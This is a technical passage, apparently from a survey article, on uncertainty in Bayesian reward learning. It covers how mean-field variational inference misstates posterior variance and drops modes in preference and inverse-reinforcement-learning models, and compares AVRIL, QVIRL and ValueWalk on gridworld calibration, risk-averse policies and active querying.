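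With a spherical prior, the overstatement falls where the data are. The exact posterior is narrowest in the direction in which the training inputs vary most, and the mean-field variance in that direction is never too small. The main theorem of Odgers and colleagues extends this to an average over the whole training set. Its proof starts from the precision matrix,

Λ = αI + (1/σ²) Σ_n x_n x_nᵀ

For any matrix A, the average of xᵀAx over the N training inputs is then (σ²/N) × [ Tr(ΛA) − α Tr(A) ], where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. Putting in V and then S gives P for Tr(ΛA) both times, so that part cancels in the subtraction:

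average mean-field variance − average exact variance = (σ²α/N) × [ Tr(V) − Tr(S) ]

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because no s_i exceeds the true variance V_ii. So the same shrinkage that makes the weights look too certain makes predictions on training-like inputs too uncertain. If the data constrain every direction, the gap disappears as the prior becomes flat. If some directions have no data, as with the writing assistant, Tr(V) grows as fast as α shrinks and the gap remains.

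The overstatement can become extreme with many weights. Odgers and colleagues consider inputs that all lie along the direction (1, 1, ..., 1), and prove that the mean-field predictive variance approaches the prior variance as the number of weights grows. In the writing assistant example, the variance along the data is 1.90 under the prior and 0.10 under the exact posterior. The mean-field variance is 0.19 with two weights and 1.87 with 1,024, so with 1,024 weights it is barely below the prior variance, even though all the training inputs lie along this direction. In each of the other 1,023 directions, the mean-field variance is less than 2% too small, and these understatements together balance the nineteenfold overstatement along the data.

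### The regression experiments

To test this, Odgers and colleagues multiplied the mean-field variances by a temperature T and looked for the value that brought the predictions closest to the exact ones. A best value below 1 means mean-field inference overstated uncertainty.

They first simulated the single-direction case with 2 and with 1,024 weights, averaging over 10,000 repetitions. On inputs like the training data, the best temperature was below 1 in both cases and far lower with 1,024 weights. With 1,024 weights, the uncorrected approximation also predicted these inputs much worse than a single best estimate of the weights did. On inputs at right angles to the training data, the best temperature was above 1 with 2 weights and about 1 with 1,024.

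A second experiment fitted a smooth curve using either 16 or 1,024 overlapping bumps as features. The exact posterior gave very similar predictions with both feature sets. The mean-field intervals matched the exact ones with 16 features but were far too wide with 1,024.

The third used real regression datasets, 500 features and 15 random splits of each dataset. To create unfamiliar test data, the researchers sorted each dataset by one input variable and held out part of the sorted data. On the training data and on similar test data, the best temperature was below 1 for every dataset and every measure of distance they tried. On the unfamiliar data, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. This is good evidence that the pattern holds outside constructed examples, though all these models were linear in their weights and had Gaussian noise.

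### From regression to preferences

A linear reward model scores a response with a weighted sum of its features. When a person compares two responses, the input x is the difference between their features. A comparison is familiar if its feature differences resemble those in the training data.

For the writing assistant, short and plain against long and technical is the difference (1, 1). The comparison it has never seen, short and technical against long and plain, is (1, −1). Suppose the posterior mean of each weight is 0.69, so that the user picks the short, plain answer about 80% of the time. Moving one standard deviation either side of the mean reward difference, and converting to choice probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, gives these ranges for the chance that the user picks the short answer:

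| Comparison | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Short and plain, or long and technical | 72% to 86% | 68% to 88% |
| Short and technical, or long and plain | 12% to 88% | 35% to 65% |

The error on the familiar comparison hardly matters. On the unfamiliar one, the evidence is consistent with a user who cares far more about brevity, far more about plain words, or equally about both. Both distributions predict 50% on average, but the mean-field range is so narrow that the user looks close to indifferent.

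This balance between the two errors is specific to the case of two weights. With 1,024 weights and evidence spread evenly across them, the mean-field uncertainty would be nearly right for the unfamiliar trade-off, and most of the error would be in the familiar comparison.

The theorem of Odgers and colleagues doesn't cover these comparisons, since people's choices are yes-or-no data and the resulting posterior is not Gaussian. One bridge is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian fitted at its peak. *RewardUQ* lists it among the existing methods for reward models, usually applied only to a small part of the network such as the final linear layer. For a linear reward model with a spherical prior, the precision matrix of that Gaussian is

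Λ = αI + Σ_n p_n (1 − p_n) x_n x_nᵀ

where p_n is the predicted probability of the n-th choice. A comparison the model puts at 50:50 gets a weight of 0.25, and one it puts at 99:1 gets about 0.01. The proof for regression carries over to this Gaussian, provided the average over training comparisons uses the same weights. How well the Gaussian fits the real posterior is a separate question.

With enough data, the fit should be good. Wang and Blei (2017), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, prove for a broad class of models that the mean-field posterior converges to the Gaussian solution above as observations accumulate. Their conditions include a fixed number of parameters and data that eventually determine all of them. Comparisons that never separate a preference for shortness from a preference for plain words fail the second condition, however many there are, so the result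 doesn't cover this kind of ambiguity about values.

There is less direct evidence from yes-or-no data. In one test case, Margossian and colleagues fitted a 25-coefficient logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as a linear Bradley-Terry model, to credit records. Reverse KL gave smaller variances than an approximation matched to MCMC, as the Gaussian theory predicts. This result supports the claim about single weights but doesn't show whether familiar predictions come out too uncertain.

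Even the mean may no longer be exact once the data are choices. *Scalable and accurate variational Bayes for high-dimensional binary regression models* (Fasano, Durante and Zanella, 2019) studies probit regression, which replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It proves that when the number of weights grows and the number of observations stays fixed, a standard mean-field method pulls the weights too far towards zero and the predicted probabilities too quickly towards 50%. That method keeps the correlations among the weights but treats the weights as independent of a hidden score for each observation. The result therefore does not transfer directly to the independent weights discussed here, though it is still a reason to doubt that their mean stays exact.

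The linear theory does not directly cover neural reward models. Odgers and colleagues trained two small neural networks, with layers 16 and 512 units wide, on a one-dimensional curve. Both fitted the data reasonably well, and the wider network had much broader intervals. This agrees with the linear theory, but they did not compare either network with an exact posterior, so we can't tell which network's intervals were closer to correct. In their conference slides, they call the extension to deep learning a conjecture.

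## When does a posterior over reward functions have several modes?

Mode collapse can only happen if the posterior has a second mode to lose, and the simplest model of preference learning has just one. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features with weights w. For each comparison n, let x_n be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and give each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1/α. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model then gives

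log p(w | D) = Σ_n log σ(wᵀx_n) − (α/2) wᵀw + constant

The second derivative of log σ(z) is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is always negative, so log σ is concave. Because wᵀx_n is linear in w, every term of the sum is also concave in w. The prior term is strictly concave, so the whole expression is strictly concave and has exactly one peak.

Statisticians call such a posterior log-concave. It stays log-concave however many features and comparisons there are, even if the user's choices contradict each other. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this model under the name Bayesian logistic regression and fits a Gaussian to the posterior with the Laplace approximation. The Gaussian can have the wrong width, but it can't miss a second mode because the posterior has only one.

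The posterior can therefore have several modes only if we change the prior, the linear link between the parameters and the reward, or the assumption that the system already knows how rewards turn into choices.

### Features that coincide in the data

The writing assistant's posterior had two separate peaks when the prior allowed only users who care about one thing, and a long ridge when the prior allowed any combination of weights. The user faced the same kind of comparison in both versions of the example, so the difference came from the prior.

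Suppose the user has made a great many comparisons between short, plain answers and long, technical ones, and has picked the short, plain answer 80% of the time. The data then fix the sum of the two weights at 1.39, and the prior decides how it divides:

- Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, an even split is 1.6 times as probable as giving all 1.39 points to one feature. The posterior is a ridge with its peak in the middle.
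- Under a Laplace prior, whose density falls exponentially with the sum of the absolute weights, every split is equally probable. The ridge is flat from one end to the other.
- Under a Cauchy prior with scale 0.1, which expects most weights to be tiny and a few to be large, there are two peaks, one near each end of the ridge. Each is about 13 times as high as the even split between them.

So coinciding features produce separate modes only if the designer also believes that people care about few things, which is often reasonable. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with a similar effect for planning problems, where a few goal states should have high rewards and most states low ones. Their prior has a peak at each end of the reward range.

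*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of coinciding features in a small simulated room. A robot knows that the room used to hold two batteries. It now finds one battery and a toy train that is still running, and has to infer the preferences of Alice, who was there before. She may have wanted the train to run, or she may have disliked batteries and used one up. The paper calls these two preferences "nearly indistinguishable". The algorithm, which had a Gaussian prior, inferred that she had both. Shah and colleagues also sampled from the whole posterior with MCMC, but they then averaged the samples, which would have hidden any separate peaks.

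### Plans that the observer never sees

Inverse reinforcement learning can produce a posterior with two modes even with a Gaussian prior, because its likelihood involves planning. In a one-step choice, Q(s, a; R) is the reward, and the Boltzmann model gives a log-concave likelihood. Over several steps, Q is the value of taking action a and then following the best plan, so it is the maximum of many linear functions of R, one for each plan. This maximum is convex in R, and its convexity can outweigh the concavity of the log σ term in the Boltzmann likelihood.

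Imagine someone who walks into a café on each of 100 mornings instead of walking past. The observer knows that the café sells coffee and pastries and that the person buys one item, but never sees which. Let r1 be the reward for coffee and r2 the reward for a pastry, each with a standard Gaussian prior, and let walking past be worth zero. Going in is worth max(r1, r2), so with β = 1 the log-posterior is

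100 log σ(max(r1, r2)) − (r1² + r2²)/2 + constant

The posterior has two peaks, at (3.36, 0) and (0, 3.36). Any path between them has to cross the line r1 = r2, where the density is at most about a hundredth of its height at the peaks. After only ten mornings, the peaks are at (1.63, 0) and (0, 1.63), and the highest density on that line is 2.6 times lower than at the peaks, so in this example more data deepen the valley between them.

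The peaks differ in both coordinates. A product distribution that covered both peaks would also have to give probability to people who like neither coffee nor pastries, for whom 100 visits in a row would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Mean-field inference would therefore fit only one of the peaks.

The unseen purchase is essential to this example. If the demonstrations show what the expert does in every state, the reward functions that make this behaviour optimal form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them also makes it optimal. Within that set Q is linear in the reward, so the log-likelihood is concave and cannot have separate peaks. This applies to Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example, in which the expert might want to be in any of three states. They specify the expert's best action in every state, so a mild preference for all three also explains the behaviour.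 Any separate peaks in that example would have to come from the prior.

### What Ramachandran and Amir assume about the shape

Ramachandran and Amir call the posterior in inverse reinforcement learning "typically multimodal", but they don't prove it. They make the remark as part of an argument for reporting the mean reward function rather than the most probable one. But Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a result by Choi and Kim that the best policy for the mean reward function can be inconsistent with the expert's behavior.

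The same paper proves that its MCMC algorithm converges quickly, and that proof needs a posterior that is nearly log-concave. Between any two reward functions, the log-posterior may fall below a straight line by no more than some amount d, and the bound on the running time grows as exp(2d). With a uniform prior, the proof obtains

d = 2βN·Rmax / (1 − γ)

Here N is the number of states and, in the proof, also the number of observed actions. Rmax is the largest reward allowed, and γ is the discount rate. Ramachandran and Amir keep d constant by requiring Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N.

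They say this is not really a restriction, because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But d also limits how much the log-posterior can vary across reward functions. If d is 1, no reward function is more than 2.7 times as probable as any other. Shrinking the rewards with β fixed makes the expert look almost random, and raising β to compensate brings d back to its old size. So the theorem guarantees fast sampling only when the evidence has barely changed the prior, and it doesn't conflict with the claim that informative posteriors have several modes.

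Bajgar and colleagues provide some direct evidence about the posterior's shape. They ran their MCMC method, ValueWalk, on a three-by-three grid in which the expert heads for a corner that ends the episode. After 50 steps of demonstration, the posterior for the corner's reward included both positive and mildly negative values. The expert might be seeking the corner or escaping from worse states, and the corner's reward could be negative only if other rewards were negative too. A continuous range of probable reward functions may connect these two explanations. Bajgar and colleagues report the spread and the correlation between rewards, but they do not report two separate peaks.

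### Neural reward models

A neural network's reward is not linear in its weights, which is enough to create extra modes. The smallest example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit and output r(x) = u·v·x. The weights (u, v) and (−u, −v) give identical rewards for every x, so if the prior is symmetric around zero, the posterior has two peaks of equal height.

Larger networks have many more copies, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 16 units has 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, orderings, and the posterior over the weights has a matching copy for each one. By the −log w rule, an approximation that keeps only one of them has a KL divergence of about 30.7 nats. That is far more than the 0.69 nats for dropping one of two equal hypotheses about a user, but dropping the other orderings doesn't change the predictions.

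A network's posterior can also have modes that correspond to different reward functions, which agree on the training comparisons but disagree elsewhere. The size of the KL divergence does not show whether modes differ in this way or only in the order of the hidden units.

### Learning competence and preference together

So far the system has known how reliably people choose what they want. Suppose the writing assistant has to learn this too. Let w be the points its user gives for plain words, and let b be the user's competence, which multiplies the reward difference. A user with positive b tends to pick the answer they prefer, and a user with b = 0 picks at random. A user with negative b tends to pick the answer they like less, perhaps because they misread the instructions as asking for the worse one.

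The user compares a plain answer with a technical one 100 times and picks the plain one 80 times. With independent standard Gaussian priors on b and w, the log-posterior is

80 log σ(bw) + 20 log σ(−bw) − (b² + w²)/2 + constant

The choices depend only on the product bw, and the prior depends only on b² and w², so (b, w) and (−b, −w) are always equally probable.

For a given product bw, the prior favours b and w of equal size, so we can find the peaks by setting b = w = m. The derivative of the log posterior with respect to m² is zero when 80 − 100σ(m²) − 1 = 0, which gives σ(m²) = 0.79 and m ≈ ±1.15. The peaks are at (1.15, 1.15), a competent user who likes plain words, and at (−1.15, −1.15), a user who dislikes plain words and usually picks the answer they like less. Any path between the peaks crosses a point where bw = 0 and the model gives each answer probability 1/2. The most probable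 of these points is the origin, where the density is about 60 million times lower than at the peaks.

The exact posterior gives a probability of one half to the user liking plain words, and would still do so after a million choices. If the designer's prior made positive competence nine times as probable as negative competence, that probability would be 90%, and more choices of the same kind would not change it. The choices are evidence only about the product, so the probability that competence is positive depends entirely on the prior.

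Unlike the exact posterior, the mean-field approximation puts nearly all its probability on one sign. The modes differ in both coordinates, and the two remaining quadrants, where b and w have opposite signs, hold less than one part in a hundred million of the posterior. The theorem on separated modes therefore applies, and it limits the less favoured sign to about 0.4%, whatever shape the factors take. With Gaussian factors, the fitted mean of w is about 1.15 in size with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the opposite sign has a probability below one in ten million. Under the symmetric prior, the sign the assistant becomes sure of depends on where the search starts.

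Changing coordinates helps here too. If the designer uses bw and w instead of b and w, the two modes share the same value of bw and differ only in w, so a two-peaked factor for w can keep both, although a Gaussian factor still can't.

### How existing models fix the sign

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study the same product with many raters. Each item has a reward, and each crowdworker has a competence from −1 (an adversary) to 1 (an ideal rater). They point out that multiplying all the rewards by a constant c and dividing all the competences by c leaves the likelihood unchanged. To remove this freedom, they shift the rewards to average zero and scale their root mean square to one.

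But c = −1 also satisfies both conditions, so this normalisation does not fix the sign. In their main simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew competences uniformly between −1 and 1, and their method still ranked the items well when it had enough data. The comparisons could not have determined the direction of the ranking, so the starting point or the prior on competence must have done so. They also describe an earlier model, Crowd-BT, that treats each worker as a mixture of a rater with rewards r and a rater with rewards −r. Crowd-BT takes its initial competences from gold-standard questions, which can settle the sign because the designer already knows the answers.

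Other models rule out the mirror image by assumption. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates how often recorded preferences have been reversed, and notes that the data identify this rate only if it is below one half. A reversal rate of 30% with rewards r predicts exactly the same labels as a rate of 70% with rewards −r. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) combines several known rewards with nonnegative weights, and requires a positive value for the parameter that converts reward differences into choice probabilities. Both assumptions are sensible for their applications, but the certainty about the sign then comes from the designer, and mean-field inference has no second mode to drop.

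### Simplicity does not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a designer cannot avoid such assumptions by preferring simple explanations. The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π in every state looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

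They measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. Adding those signs makes the program only slightly longer, so a prior that favours short programs gives the two pairs similar probabilities. The competence example is a simple case of this, with −b as −p.

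Three other explanations are simpler than a realistic one. The person might want nothing and merely behave as they do. They might be perfectly rational and want to take exactly the actions they take. Or they might be perfectly anti-rational and want to avoid all of those actions. Each explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to add details about human error, such as why irrelevant social security digits affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make the realistic account longer, but they present this as a conjecture.

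The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could contrive a language in which the realistic pair has a one-character name, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems fair. A more practical objection is that a designer can safely assume positive competence because nobody is always anti-rational. This is convincing for a person's behaviour as a whole, but less so for a single habit. Someone who looks at their phone on 80 evenings out of 100 may enjoy it, or may repeatedly fail to do what they would prefer.

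Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree about each other's motives, which suggests that they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A learning system needs such assumptions too, because without them even an exact posterior leaves open whether a person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Mean-field inference doesn't cause that ambiguity, but it can hide it by assigning nearly all the probability to one answer.

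### Which modes recommend different actions

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a test for whether such ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the unlimited data a reward function R would produce, and g(R) be whatever the system computes from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

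The one-unit network and the competence model show why the test has to include how the posterior is used. Their likelihoods have the same form, with u·v in one and b·w in the other, and both posteriors can have two mirrored peaks, so shape alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The network's reward depends on the product u·v, which is the same at both peaks, so losing one does no harm. But the writing assistant acts on w alone, which has opposite signs at the two peaks.

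The available actions also matter. In the toy-train room, a robot that thinks Alice wants the train to run and one that thinks she dislikes batteries would both put the remaining battery into the train. If the room had a bin, the second robot could throw the battery away instead.

Much of the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues catalogue produces ridges in the posterior rather than separate modes. The best-known example is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for terms at the start and end, so the best policy stays the same. Even unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert cannot reveal the change. Since Φ can vary continuously, the equivalent reward functions form a connected family, and a Gaussian prior gives that family a single peak. Mean-field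 inference therefore has no mode to miss here, but it can make the ridge look much too narrow.

Rescaling is similar. If the system knows β, it can infer how much better one option is than another from how often people choose each, which is why Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons can carry more information than error-free ones. If β is unknown, the system again can't determine the scale. In the competence example, each of the two modes is a ridge along which b can double while w halves. Moving along the ridge changes the strength of the user's inferred preference about plain words, while switching to the other mode reverses that preference.

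A ridge that is harmless in one environment can become harmful in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for both outcomes, of 3 for A and −1 for B, or of −1 for A and 3 for B all average 1, so demonstrations in this environment cannot separate them. If the action later always leads to A, its reward is 1, 3 or −1 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's transition probabilities differ in the new environment, then for any number, some reward function fits the original data equally well and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. This particular freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome.

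## What did tests of variational reward posteriors find?

Few papers have checked a variational posterior over reward functions against samples from the true one. The main comparisons involve two methods that learn from demonstrations, AVRIL and QVIRL. Both used Gaussians, so neither could have represented the two separate peaks of the café example, but only AVRIL was badly overconfident.

### One set of Q-values for many reward functions

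Chan and van der Schaar introduced AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning) in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network takes in a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and variance of a separate Gaussian for the reward there.

The difficulty is the likelihood. The Boltzmann model needs Q-values, and every reward function drawn from q has different ones, which take a planning run to find. AVRIL avoids the planning by training a second network that holds a single set of Q-values, Q_θ. For each observed step, in which action a in state s leads to state s′ and action a′, training maximises

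log π_θ(a | s) − KL( q(R(s, a)) || p(R(s, a)) ) + λ log q( Q_θ(s, a) − γ Q_θ(s′, a′) )

Here π_θ is the Boltzmann choice probability computed from Q_θ. The last term is a soft constraint, weighted by λ. It is large when q assigns a high density to Q_θ(s, a) − γ Q_θ(s′, a′), the reward that the Q-values imply for the step.

Chan and van der Schaar themselves call this joint fit "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values belongs to one reward function and cannot reflect a whole distribution. The effect on the variance is easy to work out in a simple case. In the ELBO, the likelihood is an average over reward functions drawn from q, so a q that is too wide loses likelihood, and more data make it narrower. AVRIL's first term contains only Q_θ. Suppose the implied reward equals the mean of q, and the prior variance is v₀. The terms that depend on the variance v are then

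½ (1 − λ) log v − v / (2v₀)

and their maximum is at v = (1 − λ)v₀. The number of demonstrations does not appear. In this case λ alone decides how certain AVRIL is, and at λ = 1 or above the variance falls to zero.

In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues showed how sensitive AVRIL is to λ. They tested a version that was given the environment's dynamics, using a three-by-three grid and five demonstrations. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it was between 40 and 64 in MCMC samples. Raising λ to 0.5 took it below 0.001 in eight states, while lowering λ to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. If the constraint counts once for each of the grid's five actions and the KL term counts once per state, 5λ replaces λ in the simple calculation, which would put the threshold at exactly 0.2.

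Chan and van der Schaar did not test whether AVRIL's variances had the right size. On intensive-care records, the learned policy predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics well. On a small grid, they mapped the standard deviation of the reward and found it was high where the expert rarely went. A posterior that was far too narrow everywhere could show the same pattern. Later work has reused AVRIL's design. For example, *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts its objective to text generation.

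### ValueWalk as the reference

To check the size of the variances, we need samples from the true posterior, which the MCMC method ValueWalk can supply for small grids. ValueWalk computes rewards from Q-values by a formula, so it can calculate the gradient of the log-posterior. It uses this gradient to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes long moves that still end in regions of high probability.

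Bajgar and colleagues (2024) compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler, on a three-by-three grid. A thousand ValueWalk samples and a million PolicyWalk samples showed no significant difference in the reward of any state. R-hat, a standard convergence statistic whose ideal value is 1, was at most 1.01 for every state. On a grid of 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk.

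The same paper compared AVRIL with these samples. AVRIL's distributions were much narrower in some states and gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and of an obstacle. The samples also showed that the rewards of different states depended on each other, which AVRIL's separate Gaussians cannot represent. For instance, almost all of the samples gave the obstacle a lower reward than the two tiles below it, which explains why the expert went around the obstacle.

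### QVIRL puts the uncertainty into the Q-values

QVIRL (Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning) replaces AVRIL's single set of Q-values with a distribution over them. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short embedding vector. Q-values with similar embeddings are highly correlated. Together, these outputs define a joint Gaussian over all the Q-values, so QVIRL does variational inference without the mean-field restriction.

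The rewards follow from the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 approximation, which takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance, so every reward also has a Gaussian distribution.

Bajgar and colleagues consider the correlations essential. Adding the same number to all the Q-values in a state doesn't change the choice probabilities, so demonstrations constrain the differences between Q-values much more than their overall level. A product of independent Gaussians would misrepresent such a posterior, as in the earlier example of two weights that trade off.

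The likelihood also takes the uncertainty into account. With two actions whose mean Q-values differ by m, and a variance v for the difference, QVIRL approximates the probability of the better action as

σ( βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²) )

With β = 2 and m = 1, this probability is 88% if the Q-values are known exactly and 70% if v is 4.

However, QVIRL's objective differs slightly from the ELBO. For each observed action, QVIRL averages the choice probability over q and then takes the logarithm, whereas the ELBO averages the logarithms. Suppose q is split evenly between Q-values that give the observed action a probability of 0.9 and others that give it 0.1. QVIRL's data term is log 0.5, or −0.69, and the ELBO's is −1.20, so the ELBO penalises this uncertainty more. Any success of QVIRL is therefore evidence about a method that is similar to reverse-KL inference but favours wider posteriors.

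### The test on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random eight-by-eight grids. They drew each state's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1, then made some states terminal, including the 10% with the highest rewards. A simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each. All the methods were given β, the dynamics and the Gaussian used to draw the rewards. The researchers drew 5,000 posterior samples per grid with ValueWalk. They gave AVRIL an advantage by choosing the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids.

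In this setting an exact posterior should be close to calibrated, so that its 90% intervals contain the true reward about 90% of the time. The simulated expert behaves exactly as the model of human choice assumes, which means any large shortfall has to come from the approximation. These were the results, averaged over the 100 grids:

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
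| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The Wasserstein distance between two reward posteriors measures how far probability has to move on average, in units of reward, to turn one into the other. The total variation distance between two policies measures the share of probability that they assign to different actions.

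AVRIL is clearly overconfident. If its Gaussians were centred correctly and all too narrow by the same factor, coverage of 52.1% would mean they had about 43% of the correct width. That would lower the log density by about 1.4 nats, but the gap from ValueWalk is 5.1 nats. AVRIL's errors are therefore probably far worse than average in some states. Bajgar and colleagues also found that its means stayed too close to the prior.

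They attribute AVRIL's narrow intervals to its single set of Q-values. One set of Q-values implies one optimal policy, and AVRIL ties its reward distribution to that policy, whereas the true posterior has to allow for several policies that might be optimal. They don't mention a missing mode, and the results don't point to one, since QVIRL's posterior also has a single peak and its intervals had the right coverage. The single set of Q-values may not be the only cause, because QVIRL also differs from AVRIL in modeling correlations and using a different data term.

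QVIRL's 90.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior for every state would reach about 90%. The true rewards were drawn from that prior. The expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states, so many of QVIRL's posteriors must be close to the prior.

The log densities suggest that the demonstrations revealed little about the reward of any single state. Bajgar and colleagues write the prior as N(−1, 3). If the 3 is a standard deviation, the prior alone would score about −2.52, barely worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. If it were a variance, the prior would score −1.97 and beat the posterior, which should not happen if the posterior is accurate. Much of what the demonstrations did reveal is probably about relations between states, which this kind of coverage doesn't measure.

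QVIRL does less well on predicted behaviour, which depends on those relations. Its reward posterior is more than three times closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's is, but its predicted policy is only slightly closer, at a distance of 0.21 against AVRIL's 0.25. QVIRL's approximations to the maximum and the likelihood may cause some of the remaining error.

The calibration result also applies only to small grids with a correctly specified expert. In continuous environments, QVIRL needs an extra weight on the KL term that does not come from Bayes' rule. In a separate test, Bajgar and colleagues trained QVIRL with values of β that differed from the expert's. With little data, predictions were best when the model assumed the expert was less rational than it was. But they measured the probability given to the best action and did not report how often the intervals contained the truth.

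### Returns and risk aversion

A small example shows how a posterior can make an apprentice more cautious. The apprentice knows the reward of every tile on a grid except one, and the expert's only demonstration doesn't reveal whether crossing that tile is worthwhile. Under QVIRL's mean reward, going through the tile is worth 8.0 and going around it is worth 5.2. If the apprentice instead subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, going through is worth 2.7, so it takes the longer route.

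On the 100 grids, Bajgar and colleagues computed two policies for each method. One maximised the return under the posterior mean. The other maximised the average return over the worst tenth of reward functions in that method's own posterior, a measure called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100:

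| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average over the worst tenth of ValueWalk's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | −4.1 |

QVIRL comes close to the sampler when the aim is good average performance, but falls further behind in the worst cases. Optimising for the worst cases raised its worst-case score by only 0.7, well within the standard errors of about 3 to 4. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior, which a risk-averse system relies on, less accurately than its mean.

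AVRIL's mean policy did worse than acting at random. The last row shows that a cautious policy and the truly best policy can differ greatly. The best policy passes through states the expert never visited, and the evidence could not rule out that those states were bad.

A good return is weak evidence of a good posterior. On the video game Space Invaders, AVRIL scored 658 and QVIRL 701, a gap within the statistical error. But the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations was −18.6 for AVRIL and −5.2 for QVIRL. AVRIL could play the game reasonably well while giving almost no probability to many of the expert's moves. (Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since only QVIRL's figure averages over uncertain Q-values.)

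### Choosing the next demonstration

A harder test of a posterior is to let it decide what to ask next. In active learning, the system picks the state from which the expert gives the next demonstration. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define one rule for this, Reward-EIG, where EIG stands for expected information gain:

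EIG(s₀) = E[ log p(τ | R, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D) ]

Here τ is the trajectory that the expert would produce from starting state s₀. The average is over reward functions drawn from the current posterior and the trajectories each would produce. The gain is high when the plausible reward functions predict different behaviour starting from s₀.

The writing assistant example shows how false certainty breaks this rule. When the posterior is 50:50 between length and wording, asking the user to choose between a short, technical answer and a long, plain one has an expected gain of 0.19 nats. If an approximation gives 99:1 instead, the expected gain falls to 0.008. At 100:0 it is zero, so the one question that could correct the mistake appears useless.

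Bajgar and colleagues used Reward-EIG with AVRIL, QVIRL and ValueWalk on random grids. Each method started with one demonstration and could request up to 30 more, of five steps each. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, but AVRIL did significantly worse and stopped improving after 10 queries. They conclude that AVRIL's uncertainty does not update enough to guide further queries. This fits the simple calculation above, in which the variance did not depend on the number of demonstrations.

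The choice of query rule can also cause a stall. The 2025 paper on active learning describes a grid with a "jail" state that the agent can't leave. An older rule selects states where the expert's actions are hard to predict. All actions in the jail are equally good, so even with an MCMC posterior, the rule kept selecting the jail forever and yielded no useful information. Reward-EIG led to an optimal policy within ten steps in all 16 versions of the environment. Since AVRIL, QVIRL and ValueWalk all used Reward-EIG on the random grids, the rule alone can't explain why only AVRIL stalled.

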